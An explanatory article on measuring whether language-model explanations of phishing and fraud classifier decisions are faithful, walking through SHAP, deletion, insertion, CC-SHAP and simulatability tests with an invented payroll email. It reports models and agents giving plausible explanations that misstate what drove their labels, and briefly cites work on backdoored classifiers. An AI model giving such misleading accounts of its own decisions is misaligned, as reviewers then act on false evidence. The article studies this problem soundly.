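# How well natural-language explanations of classifier decisions point reviewers to the evidence

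## What an explanation of a label is and what it can get wrong

A classifier assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels. For example, an email filter labels a message phishing or legitimate, and a bank's system labels a payment fraudulent or genuine. Security teams and banks run classifiers on far more messages and payments than people could read, and pass the suspicious ones to a reviewer, usually a security or fraud analyst, who decides what to do. For a long time the reviewer received only a label and a score, but increasingly a language model adds a few sentences on why the case got its label. These sentences are the explanation, which many papers call a rationale.

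Reviewers have little time for each case. According to Microsoft figures in Petri's *Microsoft Defender XDR Gets New AI Features to Enhance SOC Operations*, 90 percent of the emails that employees report as phishing are harmless, and an analyst can need up to 30 minutes to confirm that one is harmless. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (Sharma, 2026) cites an industry estimate that false alerts take up about 27 percent of the working hours of banks' financial-crime teams. An explanation that points to the line showing whether an email is phishing could save an analyst much of those 30 minutes, but an explanation that points to a different line could waste that time or lead the analyst to the wrong decision.

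Microsoft's documentation for its Security Alert Triage Agent, a language-model system that sorts alerts, describes where the explanation fits into an analyst's work. An employee reports an email, the report creates an alert, and the agent classifies it. If the agent judges the alert a false alarm, it closes the alert itself. If it judges the email malicious, the incident stays open for an analyst, who sees a card with the verdict and the main evidence against the email. The analyst can investigate, act, or change the classification and give a reason. For email alerts, that reason can become a stored lesson that influences later verdicts.

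### One email, four explanations

In an invented example of this difficulty, an employee receives an email that appears to come from the firm's payroll provider, whose real domain is larkfieldpayroll.com. The sender's address ends in larkfie1dpayroll.com, with the digit 1 in place of the l in "field". The email correctly gives payday as the 28th, asks the employee to confirm bank details through a link, and sets a deadline of five o'clock that afternoon. It also has a standard footer marking it as confidential and meant only for its addressee.

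The classifier labels this email phishing, correctly. But suppose that in its training data the footer happened to appear on most phishing emails and on few legitimate ones, and that the classifier came to rely on it. Delete the footer and the label changes to legitimate. Correct the domain, leaving the footer in place, and the label stays as it was. Here are four explanations that a reviewer might find beside the flag:

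- The macro explanation: "The attached invoice contains a macro that installs software." The email has no attachment.
- The payday explanation: "The email gives payday as the 28th." It does, and so would a genuine one.
- The domain explanation: "The sender's domain imitates the payroll provider's, with a 1 in place of an l." This is excellent evidence of phishing, and the classifier made no use of it.
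- The footer explanation: "The email carries a confidentiality footer that was common among phishing emails in the training data." This is what produced the label.

Label accuracy, the share of inputs whose label is correct, counts the email as a success in all four cases. Swapping the explanations across an entire test set would not change the figure. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, 2026) notes that, for a phishing system whose language model mainly writes explanations, label accuracy does not test whether the text directs reviewers to the right evidence. Vendors' figures have the same limit. For its phishing agent, Microsoft reports 6.5 times more malicious alerts identified, a 77 percent improvement in verdict accuracy, and 53 percent more analyst time spent on real threats, but none of these figures measures whether the evidence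 on the card is the evidence behind the verdict.

Classifiers do pick up cues like the footer. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced the attribution method LIME, describes a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 percent accuracy on unseen examples. It relied partly on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those belonged to the atheism class. In *PiMRef*, Liu, Teoh and colleagues (2025) examined published phishing detectors and found that one, D-Fence, depended heavily on the number of "Received" headers, the lines that mail servers add as a message passes through. D-Fence flagged 97 percent of a separate collection of 2,103 harmless emails as phishing.

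A classifier may not use a suspicious cue found in its training data. *UNMASK* (2026) distinguishes the attributes that correlate spuriously with a label in the data from the subset that the trained model exploits. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, an audit of a widely used fake-news collection, Verma (2026) found one news agency's name in 99.2 percent of the real articles and 0.04 percent of the fake ones. After Verma removed the name, along with duplicates and giveaway metadata, a retrained classifier scored 0.981 instead of 0.994 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. Diffuse editorial style carried nearly as much signal. An explanation that names the agency might therefore be right about one classifier and wrong about another with almost the same accuracy, and only testing the classifier itself could show which.

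### Where the text comes from

The phrase "the reasoning behind the label" can refer to different things, depending on which system chose the label and which system wrote the explanation.

In a self-explanation, the same language model labels the email and explains the label. The reasoning is the computation inside the model that led to the label. The explanation is a separate output, and it may not draw on the same parts of the email. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Phishing Detection, Self-Consistency, Faithfulness, and Explainability* (2025) computes how much each word of an email contributed to the label and to the explanation, then compares the results. A model that labelled the payroll email phishing because of its footer could easily write the explanation about the domain, since it has the whole email available and has been trained on many articles about phishing. Some prompts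 ask for the reasons before the label, in which case the written reasons can influence the label, but the footer can still influence it too.

In a narrated attribution, an attribution method scores the parts of the input by how much they contributed to a classifier's label, and a separate language model puts the scores into words. The language model has no access to the classifier's reasoning beyond the scores. *A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection* (Sajad U P, 2025) presents such a system. Its attribution method, LIME, masks words in 1,000 copies of the email and fits a simple linear model to the classifier's responses. The system then gives the ten words with the largest scores, the label and the confidence to a small language model, Flan-T5-Small, and prompts it to relate the words to common signs of phishing, such as urgency or impersonation.

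That instruction encourages the language model to give a familiar story whether or not the scores support it. In one published example, the classifier wrongly flagged a genuine sign-in alert, and the explanation refers to "urgency tactics". The email does contain the word "immediately", but that word was not among the ten that the language model received: "your", "update", "security", "secure", "official", "app", "activity", "account", "by" and "if". In the same set of examples, three emails labelled legitimate received an identical sentence, which described the message as routine-looking and free of suspicious words. One of the three was a phishing email that the classifier had missed, and its list included two words, "your" and "subscription", that had pushed the score towards phishing. An explanation written from attribution scores can therefore be wrong because the scores don't accurately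 describe the classifier or because the wording doesn't match the scores.

Case reports by agents are the most elaborate kind of explanation. In Sharma's system for payments, a language model takes over cases to which the classifier has given a middling score. It can call four tools, which return the transaction details, the classifier's score with its largest attributions, the links between the accounts involved, and the distance to past cases with known labels. It then issues a verdict with a written rationale. "The reasoning behind the label" could therefore mean either the classifier's computation that raised the flag or the agent's path to its verdict, and a reviewer may mistake an explanation of one for an explanation of the other. For the payroll email, an agent might look up the domain and report that someone registered it the day before. That would be very good evidence, but it could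 not have caused the original flag, because the agent gathered it afterwards. A log of tool calls shows what the agent retrieved, which a self-explanation cannot establish, but it does not show which of the retrieved items decided the verdict.

### SHAP values in plain words

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP values as a common standard for attribution, and many narrated attributions and agent tools start from them. SHAP values are based on the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a joint payout among players according to what each contributes. In a classifier, the players are the input features and the payout is the score.

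The calculation starts with the classifier's average score, before any of the email's features are known. It then adds the features one at a time and measures how much each one changes the score. These changes depend on the order, because a feature may matter more or less once another is present, so the method averages each feature's change over every possible order.

Suppose the payroll email's phishing score starts at 10 percent. With only the deadline added it is 20 percent, with only the footer 70 percent, and with both 90 percent. The footer adds 60 points if it comes first and 70 if it comes after the deadline, so its SHAP value is the average, 65 points. The deadline adds 10 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes after the footer, so its value is 15. The lookalike domain never changes the score, so its value is zero. SHAP values always sum to the total change in the score, which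 here is 80 points. An email with hundreds of words has too many orders to try them all, so software approximates the values; Sajad U P allowed 500 runs of the classifier per email.

Leaving a feature out is awkward because a classifier needs a complete input, so the missing value has to be replaced. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the theorem behind SHAP, which shows that only one set of values has certain desirable properties, holds only after someone has chosen how to replace missing values, and that this choice affects the results. One version draws replacements without regard to the rest of the email, while another uses values that usually accompany what is already there. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP the second way and then, to make the computation manageable, suggest assuming that features are independent, which amounts to the first.

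The difference matters for the payroll email. Suppose lookalike domains in the data usually appear with the footer. If the method fills in missing features with values that usually accompany the known ones, the domain makes the footer likely, which raises the expected score. The domain then gets a positive SHAP value although the classifier never uses it. If the method fills in missing features independently, the domain gets zero. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that neither version is right in general and that the choice depends on whether attributions should be true to the model or to the data. A reviewer who asks what produced this label needs attributions that are true to the model. Even then, the footer's 65 points measure only its effect on the score, not whether a confidentiality notice is a sign of fraud.

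### Plausibility, grounding, support and faithfulness

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) draws the field's standard distinction between plausibility and faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. The domain explanation is highly plausible but unfaithful, while the footer explanation is faithful but would seem odd to most analysts.

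Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind here, because it has legal consequences. It is also the kind least likely to prompt a check. A reviewer who looks for the attachment will see that the macro explanation is wrong, but nothing in the email would show that the domain explanation is. A plausible explanation is also no sign that the verdict is correct. When Sharma's agent disagreed with the classifier, it usually replaced a correct decision with an error, and it gave a coherent rationale for each error.

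Two rules for testing explanations follow from this distinction. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Passages that people have marked as the right evidence cannot serve as the standard either, because they show what the model should have used. Thirty volunteers tried Sajad U P's system and rated how well its explanations clarified the result, giving an average of 4.34 out of 5. By these rules, they were rating plausibility rather than faithfulness.

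Better decisions by users do not show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its prediction is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the predictions with highlighted words and distrust the others, so their decisions improve, even though the highlights do not describe how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing, since any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out. For example, the footer explanation omits the deadline's 15 points but is still far closer to the truth than the domain explanation.

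Grounding requires only that what the explanation cites is present in the input. The macro explanation fails this test and the other three pass. Grounding is attractive because a text search can often check it, but the payday explanation passes and is still useless. Claims of absence are harder to check. To verify that an email contains no suspicious words, a reviewer has to read all of it, which the explanation was meant to make unnecessary.

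Cited evidence supports a label if the classifier would assign the same label given that evidence alone. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (Liu and Zou, 2026), a study of sabotaged classifiers, distinguishes support from grounding and causation, and tests for it by running the classifier on only the quoted text. Support therefore depends on the classifier's output rather than on human judgment. The lookalike domain does not support the label in this sense, although an analyst would block the email because of it.

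A cited fact can have support without being a cause of the label, or the reverse. Suppose that the classifier labels the deadline sentence as phishing when given only that sentence, because the routine payroll wording that normally lowers the score is missing. An explanation that cited the deadline would then have support, even though removing the deadline from the full email leaves the label unchanged. A payment classifier, on the other hand, might react to a large amount only when the payee is new. Neither fact alone would produce the flag, so neither has support on its own, but removing either one would remove the flag.

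| What the explanation cites | Present in the email? | Same label from this alone? | Did it produce the label? | Evidence of phishing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macro in an attachment | No | Nothing to test | No | Would be, if it existed |
| Payday on the 28th | Yes | No | No | No |
| Lookalike domain | Yes | No | No | Strong |
| Deadline | Yes | Yes | Only a small part | Weak |
| Confidentiality footer | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the most part | No |

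### Evidence about the case and evidence about the classifier

An analyst with two minutes to decide whether to quarantine the payroll email wants evidence about the case. The domain explanation provides it, because the analyst can settle the matter by comparing two strings of letters. The footer explanation would serve this analyst badly, even though it is faithful. Plenty of legitimate business mail carries a confidentiality notice, so a sensible person who learns that the notice caused the flag may well overturn it and return a real phishing email to the employee's inbox.

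Suppose two more emails arrive the following week. One is a supplier's genuine invoice with the same footer, and the classifier flags it. The other comes from a lookalike domain and has no footer, and the classifier lets it through. Someone who had read the footer explanation could have predicted both errors, while someone who had read the domain explanation would have expected the opposite outcome each time. People need evidence about the classifier to decide how far to trust its next flag, and sometimes the same person also needs evidence about the email. In Microsoft's workflow, the analyst who acts on an email may also write the feedback that shapes later verdicts, and an analyst who believes the system already recognises lookalike domains has no reason to write feedback about them.

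Something like the footer example actually happened with a payment-fraud classifier. Sharma worked with PaySim, a set of simulated mobile-money transactions. An early version of the classifier scored 0.998 out of 1 on average precision, which measures how well it ranked frauds above ordinary payments. It scored so high because of how the balances were recorded. The change in the sender's recorded balance matched the amount sent to within one unit of currency in 99.45 percent of the fraudulent transactions, against 21.3 percent of the legitimate ones, and Sharma attributes this to the way the simulator generates data. A faithful explanation of a flag would have been that the sender's balance fell by the amount sent. That gives a fraud analyst no reason to stop a payment, but it is the most important fact about the classifier for whoever maintains it. Sharma removed the balance fields before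 going on.

The two kinds of evidence coincide when the classifier decides by checking what a reviewer would check. The detector that Liu and colleagues built extracts the identity that a sender claims, looks up that organisation's official email domains, and raises an alert if the actual domain is not among them and the email also asks the recipient to do something. Its explanation names the claimed sender and the unofficial address. For the payroll email, this would amount to the domain explanation, except that the domain would now have produced the label. The two kinds of evidence still don't match completely, because a neural network picks out the claimed identity and the explanation does not cover how. The label can also be wrong. The detector flagged a genuine *Wall Street Journal* newsletter because it came from dowjones.com, the domain of the newspaper's parent company. The mismatch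 was real, but a reviewer who knew who owns the newspaper could have quickly cleared the email.

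## How faithfulness is measured separately from accuracy

A tester needs only the correct labels to calculate label accuracy. Faithfulness has no equivalent reference, because nobody has a record of the reasons inside a neural network, so researchers infer them from the classifier's behaviour. They delete part of an input, add a word to it or present a similar case, then compare the classifier's response with what the explanation would lead them to expect. None of the measures below uses the correct label, so an explanation of a wrong label can get a perfect score.

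### Removing the cited evidence

The most direct check is to delete the text that an explanation cites and run the classifier again. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each label, turned this check into two scores. Both use the probability that the classifier assigns to the label it originally chose:

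Comprehensiveness = probability on the full input − probability without the cited text

Sufficiency = probability on the full input − probability on the cited text alone

Suppose an explanation quotes the footer of the payroll email and, using new invented figures, the phishing probability is 0.95 on the full email, 0.40 without the footer and 0.90 on the footer alone. Comprehensiveness is then 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55, and sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05. High comprehensiveness is good because it means the probability fell sharply without the footer, and low sufficiency is good because it means the footer alone kept the probability close to its original value. Comprehensiveness is negative when the deletion raises the probability, which would be strange if the deleted text were the reason for the label.

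| Cited text | Probability without it | Probability on it alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Footer | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Deadline | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Lookalike domain | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.85 |
| The whole email | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.00 |

The last row shows that an explanation can get the best possible scores by quoting everything, which gives the reviewer no useful information. The scores are therefore informative only for quotations of limited length. For attribution methods, which score every word, DeYoung and colleagues keep only as many top-scoring words as people marked on average in that dataset, or average the results over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of words. They also report scores for randomly chosen words as a baseline, because the scores depend heavily on the classifier. On one dataset of sentence pairs, random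 words had a sufficiency of 0.487, while words chosen by the network's attention weights had 0.583, which is worse than chance.

Deletion can miss a real cause when the input contains another that would produce the same decision. If a payment classifier flags any transfer that has either of two warning signs, and a transfer has both, deleting one sign changes nothing. An explanation that names only that sign therefore has a comprehensiveness of zero, even though the sign is enough to trigger the flag.

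The method also needs a passage to delete, and many explanations don't quote one. "The message creates a sense of urgency" might refer to one word or to the whole email. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) partly solved this problem by turning the explanation into a new input. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and many of their explanations had a fixed form such as "X is the same as Y". The researchers gave X and Y back to the model as a new pair and checked whether its answer stayed the same. They could build a new input for 39 to 45 percent of the sentence pairs, but found no way to build one for a set of common-sense questions. Phishing explanations would be harder still, because a sentence saying that the sender's domain imitates the payroll provider's is not an email, and a filter might flag it just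 for its vocabulary.

In *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems*, Kong, Youssef and colleagues (2026) had a language model label short strings of tokens that describe network messages, then copy out the exact tokens that supported each label. They ran the model again with only those tokens, and again without them. The explanation passes the first test if the label stays the same and the model's confidence falls by no more than a set amount. It passes the second if the label changes or confidence falls by at least that amount. Because the confidence score is the model's own estimate, they give more weight to changes in the label.

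A common objection to all these tests is that removing text creates unnatural inputs. A footer with no email around it is unlike anything in the training data, so the classifier's response may reflect how it handles fragments rather than emails. DeYoung and colleagues mention but do not adopt one remedy, ROAR, which retrains the model after the deletions so that it adapts to the gaps. But retraining produces a different model, so the high score of Verma's retrained fake-news classifier, for example, cannot show whether the original relied on the news agency's name.

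An easier control is to delete the same number of words at random. This damages the email to a similar degree, so if deleting the footer lowers the probability far more, the damage alone is unlikely to be the reason. A tester could also replace the footer with a different, equally ordinary one, which leaves an email that someone might really have sent. Neither control fully solves the problem for sufficiency, because a short quotation on its own will nearly always be unlike the whole emails the classifier was trained on.

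### Adding a word and looking for it in the explanation

Atanasova and colleagues also proposed the counterfactual insertion test, which adds text instead of deleting it. The tester inserts one or more words into an input and runs the model again. If the label changes, the insertion made a difference, so the new explanation should mention it. Writing x for the input, W for the inserted words and f for the model's label:

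If f(x with W) ≠ f(x), and the new explanation mentions nothing from W, the explanation is unfaithful.

In one example, a model was given a text about a man in a black suit playing an instrument, and answered that it neither supported nor contradicted the claim "A tall person in a suit". After the researchers changed "suit" to "blue suit" in the claim, the model answered that the text contradicted it, which makes sense because the man's suit was black. But the model's explanation was "A man is not a tall person", which did not mention the colour.

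A tester might insert "internal" before "payroll notice" in the payroll email and find that the label changes to legitimate. The new explanation passes the test if it mentions the word "internal" and fails if it cites only something else, such as the correct payday. The method's main advantage is that the tester knows the word mattered without working out how the classifier reasons in general.

The overall score is the percentage of test inputs for which the tester finds a failure, so it depends on how well the tester searches. For one of the models that Atanasova and colleagues tested on sentence pairs, inserting random adjectives and adverbs changed the label for 38.85 percent of inputs, and the explanation left out the inserted word in 60.39 percent of those cases, giving a failure rate of 23.46 percent of all inputs. A language model trained to propose insertions changed the label for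 56.70 percent of inputs, and the explanation left out the word in 46.12 percent of those cases, or 26.15 percent of all inputs. The trained editor produced the higher overall failure rate even though the explanations mentioned its words more often. The researchers warn against reading such figures as a general rate of unfaithfulness. More recent versions of the test use stronger editors. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025), for example, prompts a GPT model for 20 different insertions per input.

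A failure is not always conclusive, because the added word could make the model rely on a different part of the input, and an explanation that named that part would be faithful. Atanasova and colleagues expect such cases to be rare but leave the question to later work. A pass is even less conclusive, because it shows only that the model reported the added word, not that it would report the footer already in the email.

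Insertion tests also give no result when inserting a word doesn't change the label, which could exclude most inputs for a stable classifier. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, point out that a shift in probability from 49 to 51 percent would count as important because it changes the top label, while a shift from 1 to 49 percent would not. They also found a second flaw, similar to the one in the deletion scores. A model that copies the whole input into its explanation can never fail, because the explanation always contains the inserted word.

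Their solution, the correlational counterfactual test, has two parts. First, they measure how far each insertion shifts the label probabilities, using half the sum of the absolute changes. With only two labels, this is simply the change in the phishing probability. They then calculate the correlation between the size of the shift and whether the explanation mentions the word. Here are four insertions into the payroll email, whose original phishing probability is 0.95:

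| Inserted word | New phishing probability | Shift | Does the label change? | Does the explanation mention it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| internal | 0.45 | 0.50 | Yes | Yes |
| scheduled | 0.55 | 0.40 | No | No |
| secure | 0.93 | 0.02 | No | Yes |
| brief | 0.95 | 0.00 | No | No |

The explanation passes the original test because it mentions the only word that changed the label. But the correlation is just 0.13, because the explanations ignore "scheduled", which moved the probability by 40 points, and mention "secure", which hardly moved it. If they had mentioned "scheduled" instead of "secure", the correlation would have been 0.99. Copying out the whole email no longer improves the score, because the correlation can't be calculated unless the explanations leave out some words.

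The new test requires the model's probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide. In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) offer a simplified version that works without them and report that it captures most of the variance of the original. Both versions check only whether the explanation mentions a word. An explanation that called "internal" a sign of phishing would therefore get credit, even though the word had lowered the classifier's estimated probability of phishing.

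### Comparing what drives the label with what drives the explanation

*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) proposed CC-SHAP, a measure for self-explanations that needs no specially written inputs. The idea is that if a footer in the input drove the label, for example, it should also drive the text of the explanation.

The calculation starts with SHAP values for the label, one for each token of the email, a token being a word or part of a word. Dividing each value by the sum of all the absolute values turns them into shares. An explanation consists of many tokens, so the method computes a set of shares for each token that the model writes and then averages them. This gives one list of shares for the label, a, and one for the explanation, b. CC-SHAP is the cosine similarity of the two lists:

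CC-SHAP = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The cosine similarity of two lists of numbers is the sum of their item-by-item products divided by the product of their vector lengths. It is 1 if both lists have the same proportions, 0 if the item-by-item products add up to zero, and −1 if the lists have the same proportions but opposite signs.

Suppose a language model labels the payroll email and, unlike the classifier in the earlier examples, gives the domain a little weight. If the tokens are grouped into four parts, the shares for the label are 0.5 for the footer, 0.3 for the deadline, 0.1 for the request for bank details and 0.1 for the domain. The shares for the explanation, which is mostly about the domain, are 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 in the same order. Multiplying the matching shares gives 0.05, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.05, which add up to 0.16. Each list has a length of 0.6, so CC-SHAP is 0.16 / (0.6 × 0.6),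 or about 0.44, which means the model used the email quite differently for the label and the explanation.

Parcalabescu and Frank's test took about four minutes per example, while the simplest alternatives need only two runs of the model. Its results hardly varied between runs, even when the wording of the explanation did, because the test ignores what the explanation means. This also means that a false explanation could get a high score. Suppose the confidentiality footer of an email drove the label, but the model wrote "The confidentiality footer played no part in this decision." The model would have drawn heavily on the footer for both the label and the explanation, so the test could rate the explanation as faithful.

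Parcalabescu and Frank, who invented CC-SHAP, argue that it and the other tests measure self-consistency, meaning whether a model's outputs fit together, and not faithfulness to the model's inner workings. A label and its explanation could match even if separate parts of the network produced them. The two researchers therefore treat consistency as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, and regard a true measure of faithfulness as an unsolved problem.

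Siegel and colleagues disagree in an appendix to their 2024 paper. They argue that if changing an input shifts the model's output, the tester has learned that the model's reasoning depends on that input and can check whether the explanation reflects this. They add that looking inside a model doesn't guarantee a better test. One method that searched a model's internal activations for stored knowledge often picked up unrelated features.

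The reply is convincing for insertion tests, which compare what an explanation mentions with a dependence that the tester has observed. It is less convincing for CC-SHAP. The first list of shares describes how the label actually depends on the email, but the second describes what the model drew on while writing the explanation, not what the explanation says.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing faithfulness tests do not suit self-explanations. A model generates its explanation by the same process as its label and has no access to information about how it reached that label, so the paper considers real introspection unlikely. It also notes that asking for an explanation can lower a model's performance on the task. Results from testing a phishing filter with explanations switched on may therefore not apply when the filter runs without them.

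### Predicting the classifier from its explanation

An analyst who has read why the classifier flagged one email should be better at guessing what it will do with the next. Simulatability gain puts a number on this:

Simulatability gain = accuracy of predictions with the explanation − accuracy without it

Here a prediction is accurate if it matches the classifier's label, even when that label is wrong. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses language models as the observers. One model answers a question and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, sees the question, the answer and a related question, and predicts how the first model will answer the related one, once without the explanation and once with it. Since the predictor knows the original answer both times, an explanation that merely repeats it does not improve the prediction.

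Suppose an observer has to predict the filter's labels for ten emails similar to the payroll email, some with the footer and some with lookalike domains. Without an explanation, the observer gets six right. The footer explanation raises this to nine, a gain of 0.30, while the domain explanation lowers it to four, a gain of −0.20. Mayne and colleagues also divide the gain by the largest improvement possible, which is 1 minus the accuracy without the explanation. The normalised gains are 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75 and −0.20 / 0.40 = −0.50. This makes easy and hard cases comparable, because a gain of five percentage points removes half of the remaining errors when accuracy starts at 90 percent but only a tenth when it starts at 50 percent.

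The result depends greatly on the choice of related cases. Changing one detail at a time misses the combined effect of several details, and inserting random words produces text that nobody would write. A related case that is too distant tests something other than faithfulness. In an example that Mayne and colleagues take from earlier work, a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. The predictor then has to say whether the model would answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. Even if the explanation is faithful, the predictor can't work this out, because it doesn't know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill.

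The researchers therefore took their related cases from real records, such as those of patients, employees and bank customers, and allowed at most two features to differ. Payment data would suit this approach well. Emails have no fixed list of features, so a tester would probably need to use a language model to write the variants, as the researchers did for one additional dataset.

A perfect normalised gain is often impossible because a model may answer the same question differently from one run to the next. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always knew the most likely answer would have reached only 77.8 percent, compared with the measured 35.6 percent. The score is also an average, so it can be good even when some explanations are badly misleading. The predictors are language models, which may interpret an explanation differently than a fraud analyst would.

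The most serious doubt is whether the gain comes from information about the model or about the task. An explanation of a heart-disease diagnosis might include the fact that chest pain during exercise matters, which would help the predictor with almost any competent model. Mayne and colleagues tested for this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The normalised gain fell in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. In the GPT-5 family, for example, it fell from 35.9 to 31.7 percent.

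Models' own explanations therefore contain some information that an outside model's lack. But between 88 and 95 percent of the gain remained after the swap, so another model could supply most of the useful information from the question and the answer alone. The outside model may well have given the real reasons, since capable models often weigh the same medical facts in the same way. But only the difference between the two figures is evidence that an explanation contains information particular to the model that wrote it. The control would be especially useful for the payroll email, because an outside model would almost certainly write about the lookalike domain, and an explanation citing the footer would show a large advantage over that.

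### Whether the measures agree

Parcalabescu and Frank ran eight tests, including CC-SHAP and the insertion test, on 11 language models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on sentence pairs, the share of explanations that passed ranged from 1 to 65 percent, depending on the test. GPT-2, a much older and weaker model, scored either 0 or 100 percent on several tests. Its answers rarely changed after the edits, so it failed tests that required a different answer and passed those that required the same one. CC-SHAP agreed most often with the insertion test.

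Some of that spread arises because five of the eight tests were designed for reasoning that a model writes before its answer, known as a chain of thought. Several of them alter the reasoning, for instance by cutting it short or adding a mistake, and check whether the answer changes. They measure whether the answer depends on the written text, which Siegel and colleagues call causal faithfulness. An explanation written after the label cannot have influenced it, so applying such a test to it would be meaningless. A tester can only check whether the explanation describes the decision correctly.

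Closely related measures can also disagree. Siegel and colleagues applied the original insertion test and their correlational version to the same explanations from the largest Llama 2 model. The insertion test found 24.1 percent of explanations unfaithful on multiple-choice questions and 29.3 percent on sentence pairs, which makes the multiple-choice explanations look better. The correlations were 0.083 for multiple-choice questions and 0.411 for sentence pairs, which makes the sentence-pair explanations look better. The multiple-choice explanations tended to repeat large parts of the question, so they mentioned the inserted word whether or not it had affected the answer.

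In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether improving one measure of faithfulness improves the others. They trained three small models to write reasoning that scored well on a chosen measure, then scored the results on all six measures in the study. Training on one of the four measures that involve altering the written reasoning improved another of the four in 45 of 72 comparisons on one dataset and 51 of 72 on the other, so gains carried over more often than not, but not reliably. When they trained models to react to inserted mistakes, the score for staying steady under harmless rewording fell in 8 of 12 cases.

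Results were better for a measure that makes the model unlearn the knowledge behind a step of its reasoning and checks whether the answer changes. Training on this measure improved the scores based on the input and the written reasoning in 47 of 55 comparisons. CC-SHAP also generally rose, whichever measure the researchers trained on. These results come from chains of thought on multiple-choice questions, so they may not apply to a few sentences written after a phishing verdict. Sun and colleagues also do not claim that any of the measures is valid, because there is no gold standard to compare them with. Agreement between measures would not show that they are valid, since two measures can share a flaw.

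*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) used two faithfulness measures to choose which of a model's explanations to include as examples in later prompts. The measures often gave conflicting results, so the choice of measure changed which explanations were included and how much the examples helped. A security team that kept only the "most faithful" explanations for training its analysts would face the same problem.

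Researchers disagree about whether larger models explain themselves more faithfully. In a 2025 study of 75 models, Siegel and colleagues found that larger models did better on every measure they used. Parcalabescu and Frank found no clear trend, and Mayne and colleagues found a trend in some model families but not among the leading commercial models. The studies used different models and tasks as well as different measures, so the measures may not be the only cause of the disagreement.

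Two measures can disagree without either being faulty. The deadline in the payroll email supports the label but is only a small part of its cause, so a test of support and a test of causation should give different answers. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, concludes that no single measure is enough for every task. A claim that a product's explanations are "80 percent faithful" therefore means little unless the vendor states the measure, the kind of change made to the inputs, and the score of a random or copied explanation on the same test.

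### Accurate labels with unfaithful explanations, and the reverse

None of the measures depends on the correct label, so a classifier can do well on accuracy and badly on faithfulness, or the reverse. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Phishing Detection, Self-Consistency, Faithfulness, and Explainability* reports a small test with 20 phishing emails in which one model averaged 0.97 on CC-SHAP but recognised only 40 percent of the emails as phishing, while another averaged 0.12 and recognised 80 percent.

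The table shows what this means for a reviewer in two cases. The payroll email is phishing. The supplier's invoice is genuine, but the classifier flags it because it has the same footer.

| | Faithful explanation | Unfaithful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Accurate label** | The classifier flags the payroll email and the explanation cites the footer. The reviewer learns the real cause but finds it unconvincing, and may release a phishing email. With a classifier that relied on the domain, the reviewer could confirm the flag in seconds. | The classifier flags the payroll email and the explanation cites the lookalike domain. The reviewer checks the domain, blocks the email and is right to do so, but now believes that the classifier recognises lookalike domains. |
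| **Inaccurate label** | The classifier flags the invoice and the explanation cites the footer. The reviewer sees that a footer proves nothing, clears the invoice and can tell the maintainers what went wrong. | The classifier flags the invoice and the explanation cites pressure to pay quickly. The invoice does have a due date, so the reviewer may block a genuine bill, or spend time ringing the supplier and still not learn why the flag appeared. |

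A weak reason is a useful warning when the label is wrong, but a reviewer looking at a flagged email doesn't know whether the label is wrong. The reviewer also can't measure the faithfulness of a single explanation during a two-minute review unless someone reruns the classifier on altered copies of the email. Testers can estimate beforehand how often correct and incorrect labels occur with faithful and unfaithful explanations. To do this, they need to score labels and explanations on the same set of emails and report the frequency of each of the four combinations instead of two separate averages.

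## Experiments that change the input or plant a cue

Most experiments on whether explanations mention what changed a language model's answers test the model's own explanations. Researchers plant a cue in the input or change one fact in it, run the model many times, and check whether the explanations mention what changed the answers.

### Hints planted in the question

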